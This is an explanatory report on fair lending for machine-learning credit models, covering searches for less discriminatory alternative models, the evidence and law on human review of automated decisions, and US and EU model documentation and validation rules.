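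Upstart measures the difference between the two models directly. Suppose a model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points on five folds, and an alternative has an error 5 points higher on each. The original's average error is 500, with a standard error of 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is within the monitor's range. But the alternative fails Upstart's comparison because it is worse on every fold.

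Upstart has the better test of which model is more accurate, but the legal question is whether the alternative would serve the business about as well. With enough data, even a trivial loss of accuracy becomes statistically significant. The monitor's range has a similar flaw, because it shrinks as testing increases. With fifteen folds it would have shrunk to about 5 points, so a lender could narrow its obligations by testing its model more.

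A tolerance set in money would address the question more directly. Investors might well object to losing 3.6% of their expected profit, and Upstart argued that its funding depends on accurate predictions. But the monitor's profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which favours that model. The monitor also compared a simpler pair of models on later loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to fit it, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This result only weakly supports a generous tolerance, because the monitor had used data that included those later loans to decide which inputs to remove.

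In the final report, Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because developers optimise the original model for the same measure used in the comparison. Some other lenders set looser limits, such as a 5% fall in the KS statistic, another measure of how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities. It has developed a form of adversarial debiasing, which it plans to use mainly when the ratio falls below 0.80. The monitor did not verify the claim or the method.

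### What federal examiners found

CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that its examiners ran similar searches on credit card lenders' models. The examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used open-source debiasing tools to build alternative models, keeping the lenders' credit strategy and machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting comparably well. They told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves and to document the business need that each model served.

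These findings are important because the examiners had access to models in use. But the CFPB gives no figures for the gaps or the accuracy lost, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy a model could lose before the examiners stopped regarding it as comparable, which was the point in dispute at Upstart. The CFPB also generally writes "institutions" even if a finding concerns only one.

Examiners also looked at car lenders, some of whose models had more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without assessing how much it added, even if it helped predict a protected trait. They also had not checked that their method of selecting reasons for refusal letters was accurate.

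### Proving that an alternative exists

An applicant who sues has much less access than an examiner. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the applicant could prove that an alternative exists without building it. The method estimates a frontier, the lowest prediction loss a model can achieve for each size of gap between groups. If the contested model's loss is well above the frontier, the lender could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

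The claimant would proceed as follows:

1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the number of records behind it.
2. Train small models with different values of λ and plot each one's loss against its gap.
3. Fit a curve to the best results, using the formula loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap).
4. Put in the size of the contested model and its data set to estimate the frontier that applies to it.

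N is the number of adjustable weights in a model, D is the number of training records, and f is a curve with three further constants. Because the formula has seven constants in all, a claimant could fit it with as few as seven small models, according to the paper.

Their own experiments used many more. They created 10,000 artificial people with 20 features each and ran training three times for each of 100 values of λ. The curves fitted the results well across models of different sizes, but the experiments did not vary the number of records. Several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The paper calls the method conservative because better models than the claimant's almost always exist, but it also suggests that she may choose a curve entirely below her observed results, which would make the contested model look further from the frontier.

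Another difficulty for credit scoring is that the theorem behind the curve covers models that receive group membership as an input. American law forbids lenders to use that input, with limited exceptions, so a model on the frontier might be one that the lender could not lawfully adopt. The method was designed for large models, such as those that assess video interviews. Ordinary credit models cost much less to train, so someone challenging one is more likely to lack data than computing power.

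### What a search can establish

Laufer and colleagues show that good results on existing data are not enough to make a model a valid alternative. A rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every applicant since the lender launched its model. It would be perfectly accurate on the old loans and have no gap between groups among the new applicants, but it would be useless for deciding who should get a loan tomorrow. A very flexible model can memorise its data in a less obvious way, and by the time a case reaches court there may be no unused data left to reveal this. They therefore require an alternative that one could reasonably expect to be as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to judge, for example, whether a claimant's complex neural network would outperform a lender's simple scorecard on future applicants.

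Judging a lender in hindsight can also be unfair. Two models may look identical during development, and data on later applicants may be needed to show that the one the lender rejected has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should judge the lender's choice on the data it had at the time. Later data may still help decide which model the lender should use next.

A difference in repayment rates between groups does not rule out a model that has no gap in approval rates and does as well as the lender's, though a lender might object that accurate prediction makes a gap inevitable. Suppose 90% of the 8,000 people in group A would repay, and 84% of the 2,000 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of six percentage points. It could remove the gap by refusing 480 good borrowers in group A, or 5.4% of all good borrowers. One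 measure of a model's usefulness is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves. Removing the gap lowers this score from 1 to 0.946, which is still far above the 0.4 or so that a model with an AUC of 0.78 typically scores. A model with no gap that matches the lender's may still be impossible to build, because the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay.

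Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But they show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked. So if the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, lenders have little excuse to cite this difficulty.

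Their experiments with simple searches had modest results. They retrained an ordinary model 100 times, on resampled data or with new random seeds, and chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. On a data set about personal incomes, resampling a random forest reduced the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved the predictions. With logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points but the predictions got worse. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, no reduction was statistically significant. A search designed to reduce the gap directly might do better.

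Even on the income data, the resampled forest that looked best of the 100 during the search had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and the paper advises against punishing the lender for that.

### Using race to choose a model

To compare gaps, a lender needs actual or estimated data on race or sex, and it then chooses a model partly because of its effect on a group. Critics object that this is itself disparate treatment. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. Cen and colleagues note that uncertainty since that case and fear of reverse-discrimination suits can discourage employers from looking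 for alternatives.

In the example with two equally accurate models, 900 people in group A lose their loans when the lender switches to the second model. One of them could claim that she lost hers because of her race. The lender could reply that the new model never receives her race and would treat anyone with the same file the same way. She had no better claim to the first model than other applicants had to the second, and 100 people in group B also lose their loans. The lender can also choose the model before anyone applies, whereas New Haven discarded the results of an exam that candidates had already taken. This reply weakens as the tolerance grows, because she can argue that the lender accepted worse predictions for the sake of race.

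Its strength also depends on the search method. A lender that drops variables or retrains the model can limit its use of group data to comparing finished candidates. If the lender adds a fairness term to the training objective, group data help set the model's weights. The procedure may then favour people with some feature that is common in group B, even if that feature has nothing to do with repayment. Relman Colfax describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. A feature given weight only because it narrows the gap would come close to that description, so the lender would need to check the new model for proxies as carefully as the old one.

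## The view that a person should review the decision

Even a carefully chosen model will misjudge some applicants, because it can use only what is in their files. Supporters of human review therefore want a person to examine the model's recommendation and have the power to change it. They argue that a reviewer can weigh facts the model lacks, hear the applicant's side and be held accountable for the result.

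### What a reviewer can learn

A lender with a 5% cut-off refuses the applicant with an 8.7% chance of default. Part of her estimated risk comes from using 70% of her credit limit. Suppose she owes $1,400 and hasn't borrowed any more recently, but her bank has just cut her limit from $10,000 to $2,000 because it was winding down its card business. Under the old limit she would be using 14%, and the formula would put her risk at 4.0%, low enough for a loan. The formula has no input for why a limit changed, but a loan officer could find out with one phone call.

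Lenders call facts like this soft information, because they are hard to put into a database. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimated what soft information was worth to a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

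For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. The officers did better on average. Their advantage was larger when their notes covered matters such as the prospects of the business, support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit, but each of these was associated with extra profit of only about 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent. The comparison leaves out refused applicants, so it cannot show how often an officer wrongly turned away someone the model would have accepted.

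Reviewers may be more useful as investigators than as judges of the data. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers processed hard data less well than a machine-learning model, but used conspicuous facts as red flags to decide where to ask questions. In the experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), half of a large group of lenders received a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more, especially for private clients without social media accounts, on whom the model presumably had less data. The experiment concerned trade credit, which firms extend to their customers for short periods, so it is only indirect evidence about personal loans.

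Holding a person accountable for the result depends on records such as the reasons the Chinese officers write down. An examiner can ask an officer why she refused someone, and her employer can discipline her if she had no good reason.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit can be such a decision. A lender may still fully automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When relying on the contract or on consent, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

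The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by paying someone to sign whatever the score implies. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her credit. She asked the bureau for details, but it explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

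In that case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling gives no figure for how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A lender whose staff overturned one refusal in five would have a better argument than one whose staff overturned one in a thousand.

The EU's new consumer credit directive omits the word "solely", so its right to an explanation, a hearing and a review applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer signed the refusal. The woman with the reduced card limit could tell the lender what had happened and ask it to reassess her. The lender would have to reconsider, but would not have to change its decision. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national versions, which take effect a year later and may differ in their procedures.

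Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The Act classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

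The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed lenders to automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The lender must still inform the applicant and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which leaves room for dispute about how long someone must spend on a file.

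### Two experiments with biased advice

A right to human review is of little use if the reviewer goes along with a discriminatory recommendation. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this, using 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited more than 500 members of the public as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a small sum, which was tripled, and chose how much to send back. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers for five minutes.

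The researchers then trained two models for each version to predict who would do well. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" one added sex and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the models or no advice, and earned money based on how a chosen applicant had performed. Those who had a generic model were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

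The warning had little effect. The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one, although they followed neither closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they favoured. They somewhat favoured women without advice, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the generic model. The fair model did not remove their bias by nationality.

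Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but in their regressions those preferences affected choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The advice seems to have influenced choices alongside the professionals' biases, without strengthening or restraining those biases.

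Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with biased advice. At the University of Washington, they asked 528 people recruited online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked both White candidates:

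| Candidates the model recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues also tested milder bias, based on how three real language models ranked such résumés. For high-status jobs, the simulated advice favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The advice also affected participants who considered it poor. When it favoured only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

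The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. It may have worked mainly as a tie-breaker, and the experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because a model recommended someone else. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers discarded 429 scenarios because of an error in the recommendations. Still, many applicants near a lender's cut-off are about equally good risks, so a recommendation that only breaks ties could decide a large share of the close cases.

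Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in ways they cared about and lost money if they chose badly, while the American participants had to separate near-identical candidates in a hurry. Evidence from criminal justice also varies. *Man and machine*, a 2026 paper on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, and reports that people frequently override recommendations in recent studies of real decisions. A lender therefore cannot assume either that its reviewers will defer to the model or that they will resist it.

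Reviewers may even do worse work when the model is better. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as the machine's advice improves. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and those with the better model put in less effort and judged less accurately. If the same is true in lending, reviewers would be least alert when the model's mistakes are rare and each one is hardest to find.

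### When an override helps

Overriding a model makes its decisions more accurate overall only if the reviewer reverses more wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose a model is right about 90 applicants in 100. If a reviewer reverses five decisions, four of which were wrong, the number of correct decisions rises to 93. If she reverses 30 and catches eight of the ten errors, twice as many as before, she also reverses 22 correct decisions, and the number falls to 76.

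*The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which human evaluators worked with an algorithm on real loan applications. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. "Algorithm self-contradiction", a conflict within the algorithm's own reasons, helped evaluators disagree with it at the right time. Simply thinking differently from the algorithm led them to disagree more but did not help.

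For example, a model might list an applicant's high income as a point in her favour but weigh her low spending heavily against her, treating it as a sign of hardship. An officer who notices the conflict could check her savings before refusing her.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University, one of the researchers, explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Evaluators who could see its reasons chose their overrides better, though they did not override it much more often. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu gives no figures for these effects in the interview. He warns that too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

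A separate experiment at an Asian microloan company suggests how much information reviewers need. According to *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators added nothing when they had only extensive data or only the machine's explanations. With both, they reduced defaults below the level of the machine alone. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), a university article on the research, gives these rates for evaluations with the larger set of data:

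| Who evaluated the loans | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers | 10.6% |
| Machine | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with the machine's explanations | 3.1% |

The larger set added 60 items, such as online shopping and visits to entertainment venues, to the 12 that lenders commonly use. The machine treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Explanations prompted officers to reconsider such cases, and the gender gap shrank. However, the article does not give approval rates, and a lender can also reduce defaults by refusing more people, so the fall in defaults from 5.2% to 3.1% is hard to interpret without knowing whom the officers turned away.

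Explanations of a model's decisions help only if reviewers want to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. According to Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could follow the model and approve one of two borrowers, or override it and approve both. Participants were more likely to override the model if an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But those whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the model's predictions and avoided its explanations. The avoidance faded if Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and sex, which suggests that participants had preferred not to know whether the model discriminated. A bank that pays its reviewers according to defaults may give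 them the same motive to avoid explanations.

These experiments support human review as a check on single cases. A reviewer can find somebody else's debt in a file, learn why a card limit fell, or notice that the model's reasons conflict. The gaming example extends this support to a whole group, but the explanation there named an input that officers could easily connect with sex, and many proxies are less obvious. The loan task in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gave people details such as an applicant's university, occupation and home state. A reviewer could not learn from one such profile that most students at that university are women.

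### Ten files from group B

Suppose a reviewer at the lender with 10,000 applicants has just read ten files from group B. At the model's actual approval rate for the group, 42%, she should expect about four approvals. At group A's rate of 60%, she should expect six. But so few files can easily mislead her:

| Approvals in ten files | Chance if the rate is 42% | Chance if the rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
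| Three or fewer | 33% | 5% |
| Four | 25% | 11% |
| Five | 22% | 20% |
| Six | 13% | 25% |
| Seven or more | 7% | 38% |

Five approvals are almost equally likely at either rate. If she reported a problem only at three or fewer approvals, she would miss the lower rate two times out of three. She would need about 60 files from group B for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and she would have to know beforehand that 60% was the rate to compare against. In practice, the ten files would be mixed in with about 40 from group A, usually with no record of which group each file came from.

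Someone who handles only appeals is even worse placed to detect a disparity, because every file she sees is a refusal. Group B makes up 20% of the lender's applicants and 27% of its refusals, so she might notice that it is somewhat over-represented. But if refused members of group B appeal only about 70% as often as those of group A, their share of the appeals falls to about 20%, which matches their share of applicants, and she no longer sees any over-representation.

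Successful appeals also do little to close the gap. Suppose 10% of refused applicants in each group appeal, and the lender approves a fifth of those appeals. The review helps another 64 people in group A and 23 in group B get loans. The approval rates become 60.8% and 43.2%, but the adverse impact ratio rises only from 0.70 to 0.71.

### Biases that reviewers bring

Human reviewers also bring their own preferences to the decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, found that human evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly because of their beliefs about women's creditworthiness and partly out of preference. Having people review an even-handed model's recommendations could therefore introduce a disparity.

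Chen and colleagues found related problems at the Chinese lender. Officers added less profit when they shared a hometown with the borrower, lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans they approved, or worked during peak hours and around national holidays. They also added less when they asked for hard information that the model had already processed, which the researchers treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. Hometown ties and pressure to meet targets were among the problems associated with losses of about 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent, which exceeded the gain from any single kind of soft information. Leniency towards people from the same hometown could become discrimination where ethnic groups come from different places, even though a hometown tie is not a protected trait.

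A human reviewer is most useful when their errors are unrelated to the model's, but sometimes both are biased in the same way. If a lender trained its model on records of whom its officers approved, an officer with the same habits will usually find the model's recommendations sensible. Both may overlook, for example, that an applicant has paid rent on time for ten years.

### Whether review lends a faulty model legitimacy

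Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable model by saying that a person reviews its decisions, and when something goes wrong, that person may take the blame in place of the agency or the model's supplier.

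Some of the evidence comes from Green's own research. *Man and machine* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants. People who received algorithmic advice were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

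Green wrote about governments, but a lender could use review in the same way. If a regulator asked about the ratio of 0.70, the lender might reply that a trained officer had checked every refusal. The reply would be true but would not explain the ratio. Green would require an agency to show, before using a model, that the model is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to submit that case to public review. A lender might test its oversight by mixing files with known errors into its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

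His criticism is weaker when review is treated as an individual applicant's right. The experiments with loan evaluators suggest that people can correct a model's mistakes under good conditions, and the woman with the reduced card limit needs someone to hear her case whether or not the model is fair to her group. The criticism applies when a lender offers such reviews as proof that its model does not discriminate.

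Defenders reply that reviewers fail because lenders prepare and support them badly. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises a Joint Research Centre study, recommends training, guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring and data that let reviewers see their own performance and possible biases. The study did not test these remedies, but professionals interviewed for it complained that they got no feedback and little guidance. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so training individuals may achieve little unless the company changes what it rewards.

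The evidence that training reduces bias is limited. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task common in workplace bias training. They appeared about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

More time would probably help, but it is expensive. A half-hour interview for each of 10,000 applicants takes 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three full-time employees, whereas three minutes per file takes 500 hours. A lender can at least measure how long its reviewers spend on each file. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* does this for loan officers at one of China's largest banks, using time stamps from the records of about 146,000 retail loans. If a lender's reviewers typically spent 20 seconds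 on a refusal, their involvement would be hard to call meaningful.

Reviewers also need authority, since a reviewer who must justify every override but never an agreement will learn to agree. But the officers at the Chinese lender had full authority and still lost money through favouritism and fatigue. In July 2024 the company began to judge them explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Soft information then added more value, and personal ties and similar problems did less damage, but fatigue and algorithm aversion did more.

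Reviewing decisions in aggregate is the most direct response to the problem of the ten files. A lender could record every override and compare the rates across groups. Suppose its officers overturn 320 of the 3,200 refusals in group A and 58 of the 1,160 in group B, or 10% and 5%. Each of the 378 overrides might look generous and sensible on its own, but the difference between the groups is more than five standard errors. A lender that watched only the adverse impact ratio would miss this difference, because approvals rise by similar proportions in both groups and the ratio barely moves. The comparison is of little use unless someone has the authority to change how officers use their discretion.

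## The view that validation and documentation expose violations

A lender can compare its officers' overrides across groups only if someone recorded them. Most other checks depend on records too, and supporters of documentation think the records themselves can expose violations. They want a lender to write down what its model is for, which data and tests its developers used, which alternatives they rejected, and what they changed later. An examiner can then reconstruct what the lender knew and what it chose to do.

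Suppose the lender with the adverse impact ratio of 0.70 kept this file:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Purpose: to predict default within a year on personal loans |
| 14 April | Developers choose a model with an AUC of 0.780 and a ratio of 0.70 over one with 0.776 and 0.80 |
| 2 May | Validator asks for a calibration test for each group |
| 9 May | Lender launches the model with the request still open |
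| 20 August | Credit bureau changes how it counts late payments; nobody retests the model |

The approval figures show only a gap between the two groups. An examiner who reads the file also learns that the lender rejected a model with a much smaller gap to gain 0.004 of AUC, that it launched its chosen model before answering its own validator, and that the meaning of one input has since changed. The April entry could help an applicant prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The May entries record faults in the process, which the examiner could find even if the model turned out to be accurate for both groups.

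### Inside a model file

A complete documentation file describes the model's purpose, the past loans used to build it, the inputs and the reasons for choosing them, the fitting method, the test results, the known weaknesses and every later change. Banks also keep an inventory of all their models, so an examiner can tell whether a file is missing.

The validators who check the file may be bank staff or outside specialists. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls their task "effective challenge". It requires people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Their work has three parts:

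- They assess whether the design is sound. For a scoring model, they might ask why the developers chose default within one year as the target, or how they dealt with applicants whom the bank had refused.
- They compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 9% of borrowers would default and 13% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it.
- They monitor the model in use, because applicants, products and the economy change.

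Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the bank may never see the code or the development data. A supplier can also change its product after the bank has tested it. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), American examiners may now ask whether a bank's contract requires the supplier to warn the bank before changing how the AI works.

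### American guidance since April 2026

For 15 years, the main American standard for model files was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that charters and supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with looser guidance:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
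|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused models, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

The new, narrower definition of model risk can leave out harm from discrimination. If a model overstates group B's risk by four percentage points, the bank loses some profitable loans, but the refused applicants bear most of the harm. A validator who follows the definition literally would count that harm only if it might cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

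The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete if it gives closer attention to the model's limitations. The hypothetical lender's launch on 9 May would therefore not necessarily have departed from the guidance.

The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. The April guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which can act without a person approving each step. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this exclusion leaves banks to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The OCC and the other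 two agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

On 4 November the OCC addressed part of the gap with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI. The framework sets out four illustrative levels of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that instant credit decisions are in the highest level and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. The rating depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as giving reasons for a refusal.

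The framework creates no new duties. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding. But the firm expects that banks may have to substantiate their claims of human oversight, and records of approvals and interventions would help them do so. The OCC warned that someone who merely clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight.

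Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said in late November that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also complained that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

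The first complaint seems too strong, because the risk rating refers to the duty to give reasons. The framework also has little bearing on most scoring models, since boosted trees and logistic regressions remain under the April guidance. The complaint that banks must decide for themselves what fair lending requires applies at least as well to that guidance, which describes validation at length but names no test for differences between groups.

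Federal examiners may also have less power to act on what they find in a file. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that a joint rule of the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, in effect since 2 November, focuses supervision on material financial risks and actual violations of law. A file with no calibration test for group B might not show a material risk or an actual violation.

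### The European file

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of most credit scoring systems to document them in a technical file before selling or using them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is the provider and must prepare the file itself.

The required contents closely match the earlier views on detecting violations. The provider must record what the system optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, and how people can oversee the system. It must describe its tests and include dated, signed reports. The file must include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts as well as accuracy. The provider must also describe relevant changes over the system's life and keep the file for ten years.

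The system must record events automatically, and lenders must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if financial law requires it. These logs can help establish facts that a design document doesn't contain, such as which version of a model scored an applicant on 21 August. But a lender that deletes them after six months might have no record to show an applicant who complains after seven months.

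A lender must also assess a credit scoring system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Unlike a validator's report, this assessment starts from harm to applicants. It identifies who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the lender will do if the harm occurs. The lender must notify the supervising authority of the results.

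The Act does not specify which measure of discrimination a lender must use or how large a gap is acceptable. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the file in advance. A lender could report equal average scores for two groups and leave out a wide gap in their approval rates.

### What fair lending teams told researchers

*The Fair Lending Model* gives the best available account of how American lenders produce these records. Emily Black of New York University, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Logan Koepke of Upturn and three colleagues approached more than 100 people who had worked on discrimination in financial models. The 35 who agreed included engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers from dozens of organisations. The researchers interviewed each for up to an hour, then coded about 38 hours of recordings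 and grouped the codes into themes.

Every participant who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance. The teams usually rate each model by its risk to consumers and test the riskiest most thoroughly. They first review the inputs and then compare outcomes for the models that approve or price loans.

Participants said that government examinations drive this work more than lawsuits do. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender without suspecting wrongdoing, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said their bank searched for less discriminatory models mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Participants also used news of settlements with other lenders to persuade their colleagues to do more. One participant had seen no regular testing for bias in insurance and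 doubted that firms there would start until someone required it.

The importance of examinations also limits what lenders test for. An engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in working out how to test for other protected traits, because regulators seemed satisfied.

Some teams test with adverse impact ratios, while others use standardised differences in scores or marginal effects, and they set different thresholds for further action. One institution compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates. If the model does not make the difference worse, the institution considers its fair lending risk low.

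That last test is much easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose 8% of past borrowers in group A defaulted and 12% of those in group B. A new model that predicts the same rates passes, even if another model would be just as accurate and approve far more people in group B. The past rates also cover only people the bank chose to lend to. The test is useful as a partial check of calibration, but the institution treated it as a sufficient business justification for the gap.

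Most teams that described how they search for alternatives to a model that fails its tests mainly drop one input at a time. Several participants thought this no longer works for complex models. A few described much broader searches, which generate thousands of candidates and choose the fairest within 1% or 2% of the best performance. One lender had used adversarial debiasing. A lender may therefore truthfully document that it searched and found no alternative, even though a better search would have found one.

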